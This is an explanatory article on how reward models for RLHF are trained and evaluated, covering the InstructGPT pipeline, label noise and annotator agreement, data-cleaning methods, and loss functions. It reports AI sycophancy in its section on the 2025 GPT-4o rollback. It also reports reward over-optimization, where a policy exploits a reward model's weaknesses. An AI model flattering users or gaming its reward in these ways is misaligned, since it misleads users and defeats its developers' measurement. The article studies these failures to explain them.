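# Training and evaluating reward models, and how the work differs from policy optimization

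## What a reward model does and where its training ends

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that scores the quality of the response. Developers use reward models in post-training, the stage that turns a language model trained to predict text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. The language model that learns from the scores is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and policy optimization changes the policy so that its responses score higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a reward model learns from their comparisons, and a policy then learns from the reward model.

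### Why developers teach a reward by comparison

Some tasks need no reward model. A program can check whether the answer to a math problem matches the known answer, or whether code passes its tests. A reward from such a rule or program is called a verifiable reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends making a task verifiable wherever possible, because the check takes very little compute, returns the same score every time, and lets an engineer reason about what the training encourages. Such checks mostly don't work for open-ended help. No one has written down a formula for a good condolence letter, for example. A program could count words or look for certain phrases, but a bad letter can pass both checks.

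The same difficulty appears in robotics, where RLHF began. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Its designer would need to express the goal as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation often produces behavior that satisfies the function but not the designer. Demonstrations help only where a person can perform the task, which is hard when the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human's. But people can often recognize the right behavior, so the researchers showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips from simulated robots and Atari games and asked which was better. Each judgment took three to five seconds on average. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, though it is unclear how anyone would write a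 reward for one by hand. In some domains, people also found comparisons easier to give than numerical scores, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning.

Having a person act as the reward and judge everything the robot does would take too much time, because reinforcement learning of this kind needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. A reward model learns from a small number of human judgments and then scores a much larger amount of behavior. Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment and used the learned score for the rest.

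### The three steps of InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, across a broad range of written requests. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to provide the human input. Later work built on the approach used for the resulting models, called InstructGPT.

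The first step was supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts.

In the second step, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 preference pairs, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36 pairs. In each pair, one response was labeled chosen and the other rejected. To build the reward model, the researchers took the fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer, which uses the network's internal state to predict the next word, and trained the network to output a single number instead. The training minimized the Bradley-Terry loss, a logistic loss on the difference between the two responses' scores. All the reward models had 6 billion parameters, even though the largest policy had 175 billion, because the smaller size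 saved computing power and training at 175 billion was sometimes unstable.

The third step optimized the policy with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). It used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers in place of the contractors. In the final comparison, labelers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full-size GPT-3. These results reflect the whole pipeline, including the demonstrations, but labelers also rated the PPO models above those trained with supervised fine-tuning alone.

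Policy optimization itself repeats a short loop. The policy samples responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become likelier and low-scoring ones less likely. Left unchecked, the policy can drift toward odd text that the reward model happens to score highly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another), which charges the policy for moving away from its starting point. For a prompt x and a response y, the algorithm tries to maximize the average of

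r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where r is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability of the response under the current policy, π₀(y | x) is its probability under the supervised model from the first step, and β sets the strength of the charge. The main InstructGPT models also mixed in some ordinary text prediction, because RLHF alone had lowered their results on several public benchmarks. The KL penalty is common but optional. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes runs without one, including a run on software engineering tasks that lifted an NVIDIA model from 86.9% to 92.1% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro V2.

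A reward model can also improve answers without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert distinguishes this from rejection sampling, in which developers fine-tune the policy on the top-scoring responses. Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged, so the extra computation has to be repeated for every query. Researchers often use it as a baseline for RLHF, and the expensive tiers of some chat products use related techniques to put more computing power into a single answer.

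### One prompt, from comparison to update

Suppose a user asks a language model to explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Response A says that sunlight contains every color and that air scatters the blue part most. Response B is a correct paragraph on Rayleigh scattering, with an equation. A labeler picks A. Early in its training, the reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.5, which is the wrong order, so the training step raises A's score and lowers B's. After many thousands of other comparisons, A's score settles at 1.1 and B's at −0.4, and the reward model's weights stop changing. The gap of 1.5 means the model predicts that a labeler would choose A about 82% of the time.

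When policy optimization begins, the policy receives the same prompt and writes four new responses that no labeler has read. The reward model scores them 1.4, 0.6, 0.1 and −0.9, for an average of 0.3. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used alternative to PPO, compares each response's score with the group average. The first response is 1.1 above average and the second 0.3 above, so the update makes both more likely, the first by more. The other two are below average and become less likely. The KL penalty is zero at the first update because the policy still matches the starting model. Some rounds later, the policy might be 7.4 times as likely as the starting model to write the first response. The logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, so with β at 0.1 the penalty lowers that response's score from 1.4 to 1.2. Best-of-N sampling with N = 4 would have returned the first response without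 changing the policy.

The first response may have scored 1.4 because it was simple and correct, or because it was simple and cheerful. Nothing in the loop shows which. If the reward model has learned to reward cheerfulness, the policy will become more cheerful.

### Two jobs with different data

Reward model training uses a fixed dataset of labeled response pairs. The loss measures how badly the model's scores fit the labels, and a held-out test set shows whether the fit extends to new pairs. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets. To check whether their reward models had merely learned the habits of particular labelers, they also divided the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. Accuracy, the share of pairs on which the reward model scores the chosen response higher,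 was 72.4% for labelers whose judgments were in the training data and 69.6% for the group left out. Repeating such a test later on the same model and pairs should give the same result.

Policy optimization uses a fixed set of prompts, but the policy generates the responses during training, and each update changes what it generates next. These responses have no labels, only scores from the reward model. An error that affects one response in a thousand on the test set may look harmless, but if it gives that kind of response a high score, policy optimization will make such responses common. This leads to over-optimization, where further increases in the reward model's score lower true quality. The KL penalty slows this process but does not fix the reward model.

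In practice, reward model training and policy optimization can alternate or run at the same time. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can alternate the second and third steps, collecting new comparisons on the current best policy and using them to train a new reward model, although most of their own comparisons came from supervised models. Christiano and colleagues had the policy produce clips, people compare them, and the reward model learn from the comparisons, all at the same time. They found that this helped stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. Because the reward changed while the policy was learning from it, they took this into account when choosing their reinforcement learning algorithms. They still trained the reward model by ordinary supervised learning.

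The connection between these jobs raises two questions. How well does a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs predict the quality of the policy trained with it? And does reward modeling mainly require skill in supervised classification, as the description above suggests, or experience with reinforcement learning?

### How recipes changed from 2022 to 2026

The training recipes in which reward models are used have changed a good deal since InstructGPT, and *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) traces the main shifts. By 2024, recipes such as those for Llama 3 and Tülu 3, two families of openly released models, had more stages and had added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model whose recipe centered on large-scale reinforcement learning. A preliminary model, R1-Zero, was trained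 by reinforcement learning alone, with no supervised fine-tuning, and helped give R1 its initial reasoning behavior. R1 then went through supervised training, reinforcement learning, a round of rejection sampling and more reinforcement learning.

In 2026 recipes, developers train many specialist models and then merge them into one. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the procedure for a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. After supervised fine-tuning, the developers train separate teachers for domains such as coding, search, mathematics and safety, mostly by reinforcement learning with a reward suited to each. A single student model then writes its own responses, and at each token (a word or piece of a word) training moves its probabilities toward those of the teacher for that domain. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the merged model scored 94.1, compared with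 93.9 for the best teacher. On creative writing, where no program can check the answer, merging lowered the student's score from 90.1 to 86.2. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using the same idea to merge more than ten teachers into one student.

NVIDIA's models show how quickly this spread. The recipe in *Nemotron 3 Super* (April 2026) still ran in sequence, with verifiable rewards first, then software engineering, then RLHF to improve instruction following and the general quality of interaction. Software engineering had its own stage because its long episodes held up the other tasks. By June, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) had added specialist teachers and the merging step.

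Much of training now relies on verifiable rewards, but developers still use learned graders for responses that a program cannot check. Many of them grade these responses with rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that a rubric breaks the quality of a response into explicit criteria. A language model judges each criterion, and the judgments combine into one reward, so the reward depends heavily on how good the judge is. For *MiMo-V2-Flash*, a language model graded helpfulness and safety using rubrics and reference answers, and a language model also helped programs check answers in mathematics and coding.

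DeepSeek went further and dropped the conventional reward model, which outputs only a number. *DeepSeek-V4* instead describes a generative reward model, a language model that writes out a judgment from which the developers read the score. The same network is both policy and judge, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. Because the reward model's training continues during policy optimization, the division of labor from 2022 no longer fits well. According to the report, the method needs only a small set of human annotations.

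Other developers have kept a separate judge and a larger role for human preferences. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), RLHF relies on a generative reward model that reads two responses from the policy, reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of each, then scores and ranks them. NVIDIA still used a separate teacher for RLHF in October 2026. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), this "alignment teacher" learned chat mainly by RLHF. A generative reward model compared each of the teacher's responses with a fixed response from another company's model, and the training data included newly collected human preferences.

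## Gathering comparisons and measuring label noise

Collecting human preferences, as NVIDIA was still doing in 2026, requires choosing the prompts, the models that answer them and the people who compare the answers. Some of the resulting labels will be wrong. The share of wrong labels limits the accuracy a reward model can reach on a test, and the kind of error determines whether more data will help.

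### Choosing what to compare and who judges

The prompts should resemble those the policy will receive. Ouyang and colleagues took most of theirs from customers of OpenAI's API, with a limit of 200 per customer, and over 96% of their data was in English. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a newer open dataset of about 40,000 pairs, draws on two public collections of chatbot conversations. About a fifth of its pairs concern code, and another fifth are in languages other than English.

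They had 17 models write the responses, with two different models answering each prompt. Such a pool covers many styles, but it may not include the policy's. Lambert therefore recommends comparing responses from the current family of models, known as on-policy responses, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook on RLHF, but acknowledges that the need for them is poorly documented. Wherever the responses come from, the label is only relative, so one response is still marked as chosen when both contain the same factual error.

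Annotators can compare two responses at a time or rank several. Ranking produces many pairs from one reading of the prompt, but these pairs overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them into the training data as if they were independent, the reward model overfit within a single pass.

A label can also record how strong the preference is. HelpSteer3-Preference uses six levels, from "much better" to "slightly better" in each direction. Developers often reduce these grades to a simple choice before training, but the grades still help identify weak labels. In a study of chatbots that remember their users, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days. They picked the same response in 73.9% of cases where they had originally called it much better, but in only 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

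Human comparisons are expensive to collect. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a small one, with deliveries over some six weeks and much of the early data likely to be discarded. Many teams use language models as judges instead, but these have their own biases. Wang, Zeng and colleagues note that GPT-4, the judge behind several earlier datasets, tends to prefer its own answers. In the memory study, 87 participants compared answers to their own past queries, written with and without access to facts about them. Automatic judges chose the personalized answer much more often than the participants did, and on pairs with a clear preference, a language model judge matched the participants only 59.6% of the time.

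### How often annotators agree

InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. Researchers in an earlier OpenAI project on summaries agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the InstructGPT contractors were not unusually careless. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that agreement between researchers and crowd workers at Anthropic averaged about 63%.

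Newer figures vary widely, partly because studies treat ties differently. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement near 80% among people and above 90% among language models, with ties allowed. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained experts and members of the public gave the same verdict on 70% of 209 pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. In the remaining cases, one group saw a tie and the other did not. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research ideas agreed in 44% of cases when verdicts had to match exactly, but in 90% when only opposite verdicts counted as disagreement. Two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, matched exactly in 82%.

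Some datasets report Cohen's kappa instead, a measure that is 0 when annotators agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. HelpSteer3-Preference reports a kappa of 0.890, weighted so that large disagreements count more than small ones. But its developers calculated this after keeping the three annotations that agreed most on each pair and dropping pairs where even those three were far apart. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) restored the high-disagreement examples to HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the series, and found a kappa of 0.389. They found 0.268 on MultiPref, another human-labeled dataset. A kappa from filtered data describes only the labels that were kept, so it is a poor guide to how often new annotators or users would agree.

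People also disagree with themselves: in the memory study's 75 repeated comparisons, participants picked the same response 68.0% of the time. With so few comparisons, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, but even a reward model built for one person would be trained on noisy labels.

### The ceiling that noise puts on accuracy

Suppose every pair has one right answer and each annotator independently gives the wrong one with probability e. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they agree 73% of the time, then

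(1 − e)² + e² = 0.73

and e is about 0.16. A perfect reward model would match a single annotator's labels only about 84% of the time, because the annotator is wrong in the other 16% of cases.

The same reasoning turns a measured accuracy into an estimate of true accuracy. A model with true accuracy a matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy m is

m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

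which rearranges to a = (m − e) / (1 − 2e). A measured 70% therefore means a true accuracy of about 80%. The 72.4% accuracy of InstructGPT's reward model on its own labelers is almost exactly the rate at which they matched each other. On these assumptions the model was about as accurate as one labeler, who would be right roughly 84% of the time.

Real pairs are not all equally hard. If annotators never erred on 46% of pairs and guessed at random on the other 54%, they would still agree 73% of the time, but the ceiling on a model's measured accuracy would fall to 73%, because no model can predict random guesses better than chance. A model measured at 70% would then have ranked about 93% of the clear pairs correctly. Most mixtures of easy and hard pairs lie between this case and the one where all pairs are equally hard. As long as annotators judge independently, 73% agreement implies a ceiling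 between 73% and 84%.

The formula for estimating the label error rate from agreement assumes that annotators make errors independently. Annotators who share a habit violate that assumption. Two judges who always pick the longer response agree 100% of the time, so the formula gives an error rate of zero. Language models can share such habits, so high agreement between them is weak evidence that their labels are right. A reward model with the same habit will also score well on those labels, even if it is bad at ranking responses by quality.

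An estimate of the ceiling should come from different annotators than the labels used for scoring, as *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) argues for emotion labels. Otherwise the ceiling fits the noise in the scoring labels. The paper treats a model score clearly above the ceiling as a warning of leaked test labels, a mismatch in procedure or a ceiling set too low. A ceiling also makes a low score easier to interpret. For AI-generated graphic design, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, report 61.1% accuracy for their best preference model, against a ceiling of 74.1% for a single designer. Chance is 50%, so the model's gain over chance was a little under half of what a single designer could achieve.

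### Why more data cures only random errors

Random label flips weaken a preference without reversing it. If a share p of careful annotators would choose response A over response B, flipping labels at rate e changes that share to e + (1 − 2e)p, which is closer to one half but on the same side of it. With enough data, a reward model still ranks A and B correctly, but the gap between their scores is too small. At an error rate of 0.16, measuring a close preference with the same precision takes about twice as many labels as it would without flips.

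Collecting more labels doesn't remove systematic bias. Suppose labelers choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A hundred such comparisons would estimate that rate to within about ten percentage points, and ten thousand to within about one. With the extra labels, the reward model only learns more firmly to score longer answers higher. The same happens with flattery if labelers tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

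Instructions can reduce some of this. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) were told to focus on substance, and only 5.9% of their written reasons mentioned style, while 1.4% mentioned qualities linked to sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them. But people may not notice, or may not report, what swayed them. The choice of vendor can also affect the labels. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from one company mostly gave firm verdicts, while those from another, who handled the multilingual pairs, leaned toward "slightly better". Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect a difference in training, though easier prompts could also explain it. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats misplaced thresholds between slight and firm preferences as a separate type of noise from the arbitrary labels of a tired or distracted annotator.

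Sometimes annotators disagree because they want different things. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, and read samples to find out why. Length played a part in about 40% of the disagreements they examined, and format in 20% to 32%. Outright errors in the responses played a part in 14% for one dataset and 24% for the other. Annotators also disagreed about whether and how a model should refuse a request. More labels would give a more precise estimate of how many people hold each view, but a single score per response still has to favor one of them.

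Reward model scores tend not to reflect these splits. Zhang and colleagues tested a large open reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, on MultiPref. Where annotators agreed on a winner, the model gave the response it scored higher an average 84% chance of winning. Where most annotators had called a tie, it still gave one response a 76% chance. Training on every individual label instead of the majority vote made the team's own models less confident but did not solve the problem.

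*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions whether annotators always have a preference to measure. An annotator with no view on two answers still has to choose one. According to the paper, the field has no good way yet to tell these choices from stable preferences, and averaging them does not reveal a preference if the annotators had none.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

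OpenAI's longer follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But they can also favor agreeable answers, because a user who is told that a bad plan is brilliant may well click thumbs-up.

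The problem cannot be attributed to the thumbs ratings alone, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company did not report an experiment that isolated the thumbs signal, or describe exactly how it turned the ratings into a reward.

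The tests before release missed the model's sycophancy for a related reason. The model did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. But OpenAI's measures in such trials included thumbs ratings, so a bias toward agreeable answers could raise the test result along with the reward. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the trial seemed to like it. A larger trial with the same measures would probably have produced the same result with less statistical uncertainty.

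### Repeating, filtering and flipping labels

The simplest way to reduce random error is to have more people label each pair. If each annotator errs independently 16% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 7% of the time and a majority of five about 3%. HelpSteer3-Preference collected three to five labels per pair partly for this reason. In practice the gain is smaller, because annotators find the same pairs hard and share some biases. Having others review the annotations can also help. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), at least two further people checked each annotation, and the kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706.

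A cheaper approach keeps only the pairs on which several language models agree. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) tested this on grammatical error corrections, using 50 pairs on which three models agreed and 50 on which they split. Where the human annotators reached a consensus, the unanimous labels matched it 77.4% of the time and the split ones 57.9%. Nearly a quarter of the unanimous labels therefore still contradicted the human consensus, though the sample was small. Discarding uncertain pairs may also remove useful ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that leaving out low-confidence samples generally did not help the reward model in OpenAI's early work on summaries.

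Wang, Zheng and colleagues used reward models to find suspect labels. They trained ten models on the same set of human comparisons from Anthropic, each in a different random order. For each pair, they averaged the gap between the ten models' scores for the chosen and rejected responses. The average was negative for about 25% of pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher even though they had trained on the opposite label. GPT-4's judgments mostly matched the models' scores. In a validation set, it agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest average gap, but on only 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest.

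The researchers then trained new reward models on separate slices of the data. Models trained on the pairs with the lowest gaps, about 20% of the total, did worse than chance on the validation set. Models trained on the next 20% were close to chance. Flipping the labels in the worst slices turned them into useful training data. Label smoothing, which treats each label as only probably right, also helped, especially on the most clear-cut pairs. On those pairs, ordinary training quickly drove the loss to zero and the model picked up superficial patterns. With GPT-4 as the judge, policies trained with the corrected reward models gave clearly better answers to harmful prompts but improved less on helpfulness.

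The result also depended on who supplied the test labels. On the original human labels, the uncorrected reward models scored higher for much of training. The corrected models did better overall when the tests also included GPT-4's labels and pairs where GPT-4 and the human labelers agreed. Wang, Zheng and colleagues concluded that the uncorrected models were fitting noise, which is plausible but depends on trusting GPT-4's labels. A vote among models trained on the same data can find labels that go against the general pattern. But if most labelers favor flattery, these will include the honest labels, and flipping them would make the bias worse.

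Later methods share this weakness to some degree. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the labels that a reward model rejected, which were 25% of one public dataset and 20% of another. The corrected labels produced better policies under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate probability of error for each pair instead of assuming one rate for all, which suits data where some pairs are much harder than others. But it bases this estimate partly on the gap between the model's own scores for the two responses.

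### What human checking added in Skywork-Reward-V2

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and cleaned them with human guidance. The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. In each round, annotators carefully checked a small set of pairs, and language models labeled a larger set. The team trained a reward model on the larger set and tested it on the human-checked one. For each pair the reward model got wrong, the team retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. The language models then labeled these, using similar examples that people had already judged as a guide.

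The second stage needed no further human work. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's existing label, the pair kept that label. Otherwise, the language models decided the label. Another filter compared labels with the predictions of a reward model trained only on human-verified data. In the end, 26 million pairs remained.

To find out which parts mattered, Liu and colleagues repeated one round with different kinds of checking and compared average benchmark scores. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, which could be due to chance. Human checking added 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar human-judged examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with filtering alone.

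A second experiment varied the information and tools given to human annotators. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points, less than the differences of up to 0.6 points that the researchers found between their batches of data. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had a description of the task and guidelines for each pair, and 3.2 points when they could also search the web, run code and consult language models, as long as they made the final judgment themselves. This suggests that much of the benefit came from giving annotators ways to check answers.

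In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model. But an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 pairs from the cleaned data beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. The researchers also reversed the labels on the 14 million discarded pairs and added those pairs to the training data, which raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. These flips had a better basis than flips chosen by a vote among models trained on the suspect data, because human-checked examples had guided the process that rejected the original labels.

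### Learning how much each label should count

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (October 2026), Driss, Frick and colleagues tried giving every training pair a weight instead of sorting labels into good and bad. Their method learns the weights from a small, trusted target set. After a stretch of training, it measures the reward model's loss on the target set, then differentiates back through the training steps to calculate how that loss would have changed if each pair had counted slightly more or less. It raises the weights of pairs that reduced the loss, lowers the weights of pairs that increased it, and repeats the process.

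The main training data were 155,577 votes by users of Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For one target, the researchers used 6,796 pairs in science, mathematics and coding, with labels from qualified annotators or based on mathematical correctness. They kept another 6,796 for testing. A reward model with half a billion parameters, trained on the Arena votes in the ordinary way, had a test loss of 0.663, hardly better than the 0.693 it would get by giving every pair even odds. Learned weights for the votes reduced the loss to 0.557. Some of that gain came from finding relevant examples, since the Arena votes cover many other subjects, so the gain does not measure label noise alone.

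In two more direct tests of noise, the researchers added unreliable examples and replaced human labels with a model's. When they mixed in up to 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users, the reward model often got worse, but learned weights restored its performance in almost every case. They also had Gemini 3 Flash relabel the Arena pairs, and its choices matched the human votes 68% of the time. Without weights, 45,000 human labels gave a better reward model than 110,000 Gemini labels. Combining the two sets was no better than using the human labels alone unless the researchers used weights, in which case it gave the best result of all.

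Calculating the weights takes a lot of computation, but they can be reused. Weights learned with the small model also improved reward models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. A rule for predicting a pair's weight from its text was learned on a smaller sample and also worked on the full set of Arena votes, most of which were not in that sample.

This method can correct a bias that runs through the training data because the target set brings in judgments from outside that data. It needs only a few of these judgments. When the researchers had a fixed number of science pairs, they got the best results by reserving 250 as the target and training on the rest. But the weights will reflect whatever preferences are in the target labels. If OpenAI had used thumbs ratings as the target, for example, the method would have given more weight to the comparisons that taught the model to please users.

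## Choosing the loss and running the training

A labeled pair changes a reward model only through the loss. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry loss, which needs only a chosen and a rejected response. Other losses use rankings, ratings of how strongly one response is preferred, or answers marked right or wrong.

### From a preference probability to a loss

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model of paired comparisons that suits problems such as ranking sports teams. Each item i has a strength pᵢ above zero, and it beats item j with probability

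P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

A team three times as strong as its opponent wins three games in four. A neural network can output negative numbers, so Lambert follows the usual practice of writing each strength as e raised to an unbounded score r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^rᵢ gives

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

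Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. The probability of all the labels together is a product over the pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns a quantity to maximize into one to minimize. For a single pair, with r_c the score of the chosen response and r_r that of the rejected one, the result is

L = −log σ(r_c − r_r)

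This is the loss of logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome from features. If the score were a weighted sum of features such as length and number of errors, training would be ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) traces this linear version back to 1973. A neural reward model uses the same loss but also learns the features.

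Suppose a reward model scores the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the label is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. The gradient, which determines how strongly the training step pushes on each score, has size 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. The step pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down equally. If the labeler had picked the other response by mistake, the same scores would give the label a probability of 0.31, a loss of 1.17 and a gradient of size 0.69 in the opposite direction.

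*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) shows that flipping a label multiplies the gradient by −e^(r_c − r_r). The wrong label's gradient is therefore 2.2 times as large as the right label's when the gap r_c − r_r is 0.8, and 20 times as large when the gap is 3. Wrong labels have the largest effect on pairs that the model already ranks confidently and correctly, so they are a bigger problem late in training.

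### What a score means

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score would change no prediction. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, as Zhao (2026) proves in the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*. A reward model that adds 5 to the score of every answer about cooking and subtracts 5 from the score of every answer about tax law still fits all the labels equally well, because labelers compare answers to the same prompt. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* (2025) points to a related problem for DPO, which is that the Bradley-Terry model does not always have a unique best fit.

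Scores of 2.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another therefore don't show which answer is better. In practice, one network scores every prompt, so the offsets are unlikely to be completely arbitrary, but training does nothing to make them equal. A developer who discards all training examples that score below 1.0 would be filtering partly by topic.

The offsets do little harm in best-of-N sampling, which compares responses to a single prompt. They also cancel in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average from each score. The size of the gaps between scores can still matter. In policy optimization with a KL penalty, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, the strength of the penalty. Standard GRPO is an exception because it also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which undoes the doubling.

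### The network and the training loop

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model with a new final layer, as InstructGPT's did. For each token, the network computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. The new layer, called a linear head, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. If the hidden state has 4,096 entries, the head has about 4,096 weights, very few compared with the billions in the rest of the network. Training normally adjusts the whole network along with the head.

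The head reads the hidden state of the last token. These networks process text from left to right, so only the last position has information about the entire response. In simplified form, the scoring function and training loop are:

```
function score(prompt, response):
    states = language_model(prompt + response)   # one vector per token
    last = states[position of last real token]    # skip any padding
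    return dot_product(head_weights, last)

for each batch of preference pairs:
    gap = score(prompt, chosen) - score(prompt, rejected)
    loss = average(-log(sigmoid(gap)))
    adjust the network and head to reduce loss
```

The training loop contains no policy and generates no text. The RLHF Book, the online edition of Lambert's textbook, notes that the loss is simple to implement and that most of the difficulty is in preparing the data and distributing the computation across machines.

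Data errors are easy to miss because the program keeps running. When Wang, Donoway and Murfet inspected a public dataset of 77,012 pairs, they found that their own software had cut off 2,504 of them before the end of the prompt, which made the chosen and rejected inputs identical. Such a pair always has a gap of zero, so it adds 0.693 to the loss and the model learns nothing from it. Accidentally swapping the chosen and rejected columns does more damage. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained some reward models on flipped preferences. One scored 6.1 on a benchmark where guessing gives about 25, so a score far below chance is a good reason to check whether the labels are reversed.

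### Losses for graded and ranked preferences

The basic loss treats "much better" and "slightly better" alike. The developers of Llama 2 used the extra information by adding a margin m:

L = −log σ(r_c − r_r − m)

If the chosen response has a rating of 5 and the rejected one a rating of 2, the margin m could be 3. In the worked example, a margin of 1 would turn a gap of 0.8 into −0.2. The loss would rise from 0.37 to 0.80 and the gradient from 0.31 to 0.55, so training would push the scores further apart. A margin is meant to make strong preferences produce large gaps, but it relies on annotators using the grades consistently, which the two vendors for HelpSteer3-Preference did not. The Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale, according to the RLHF Book.

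Ties cause a different problem. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, point out that a loss built for two outcomes throws away pairs that annotators judged equal, along with finer grades of preference. A fractional label avoids this. If q is the share of a vote that goes to response A, the loss becomes

L = −q · log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − q) · log σ(r_B − r_A)

For a tie, q is 0.5 and the loss is lowest when the scores are equal. For a slight preference, a developer might set q to 0.75, and the loss is then lowest when the gap between the scores is about 1.1. Widening the gap beyond that raises the loss, whereas the ordinary loss always falls as the gap widens.

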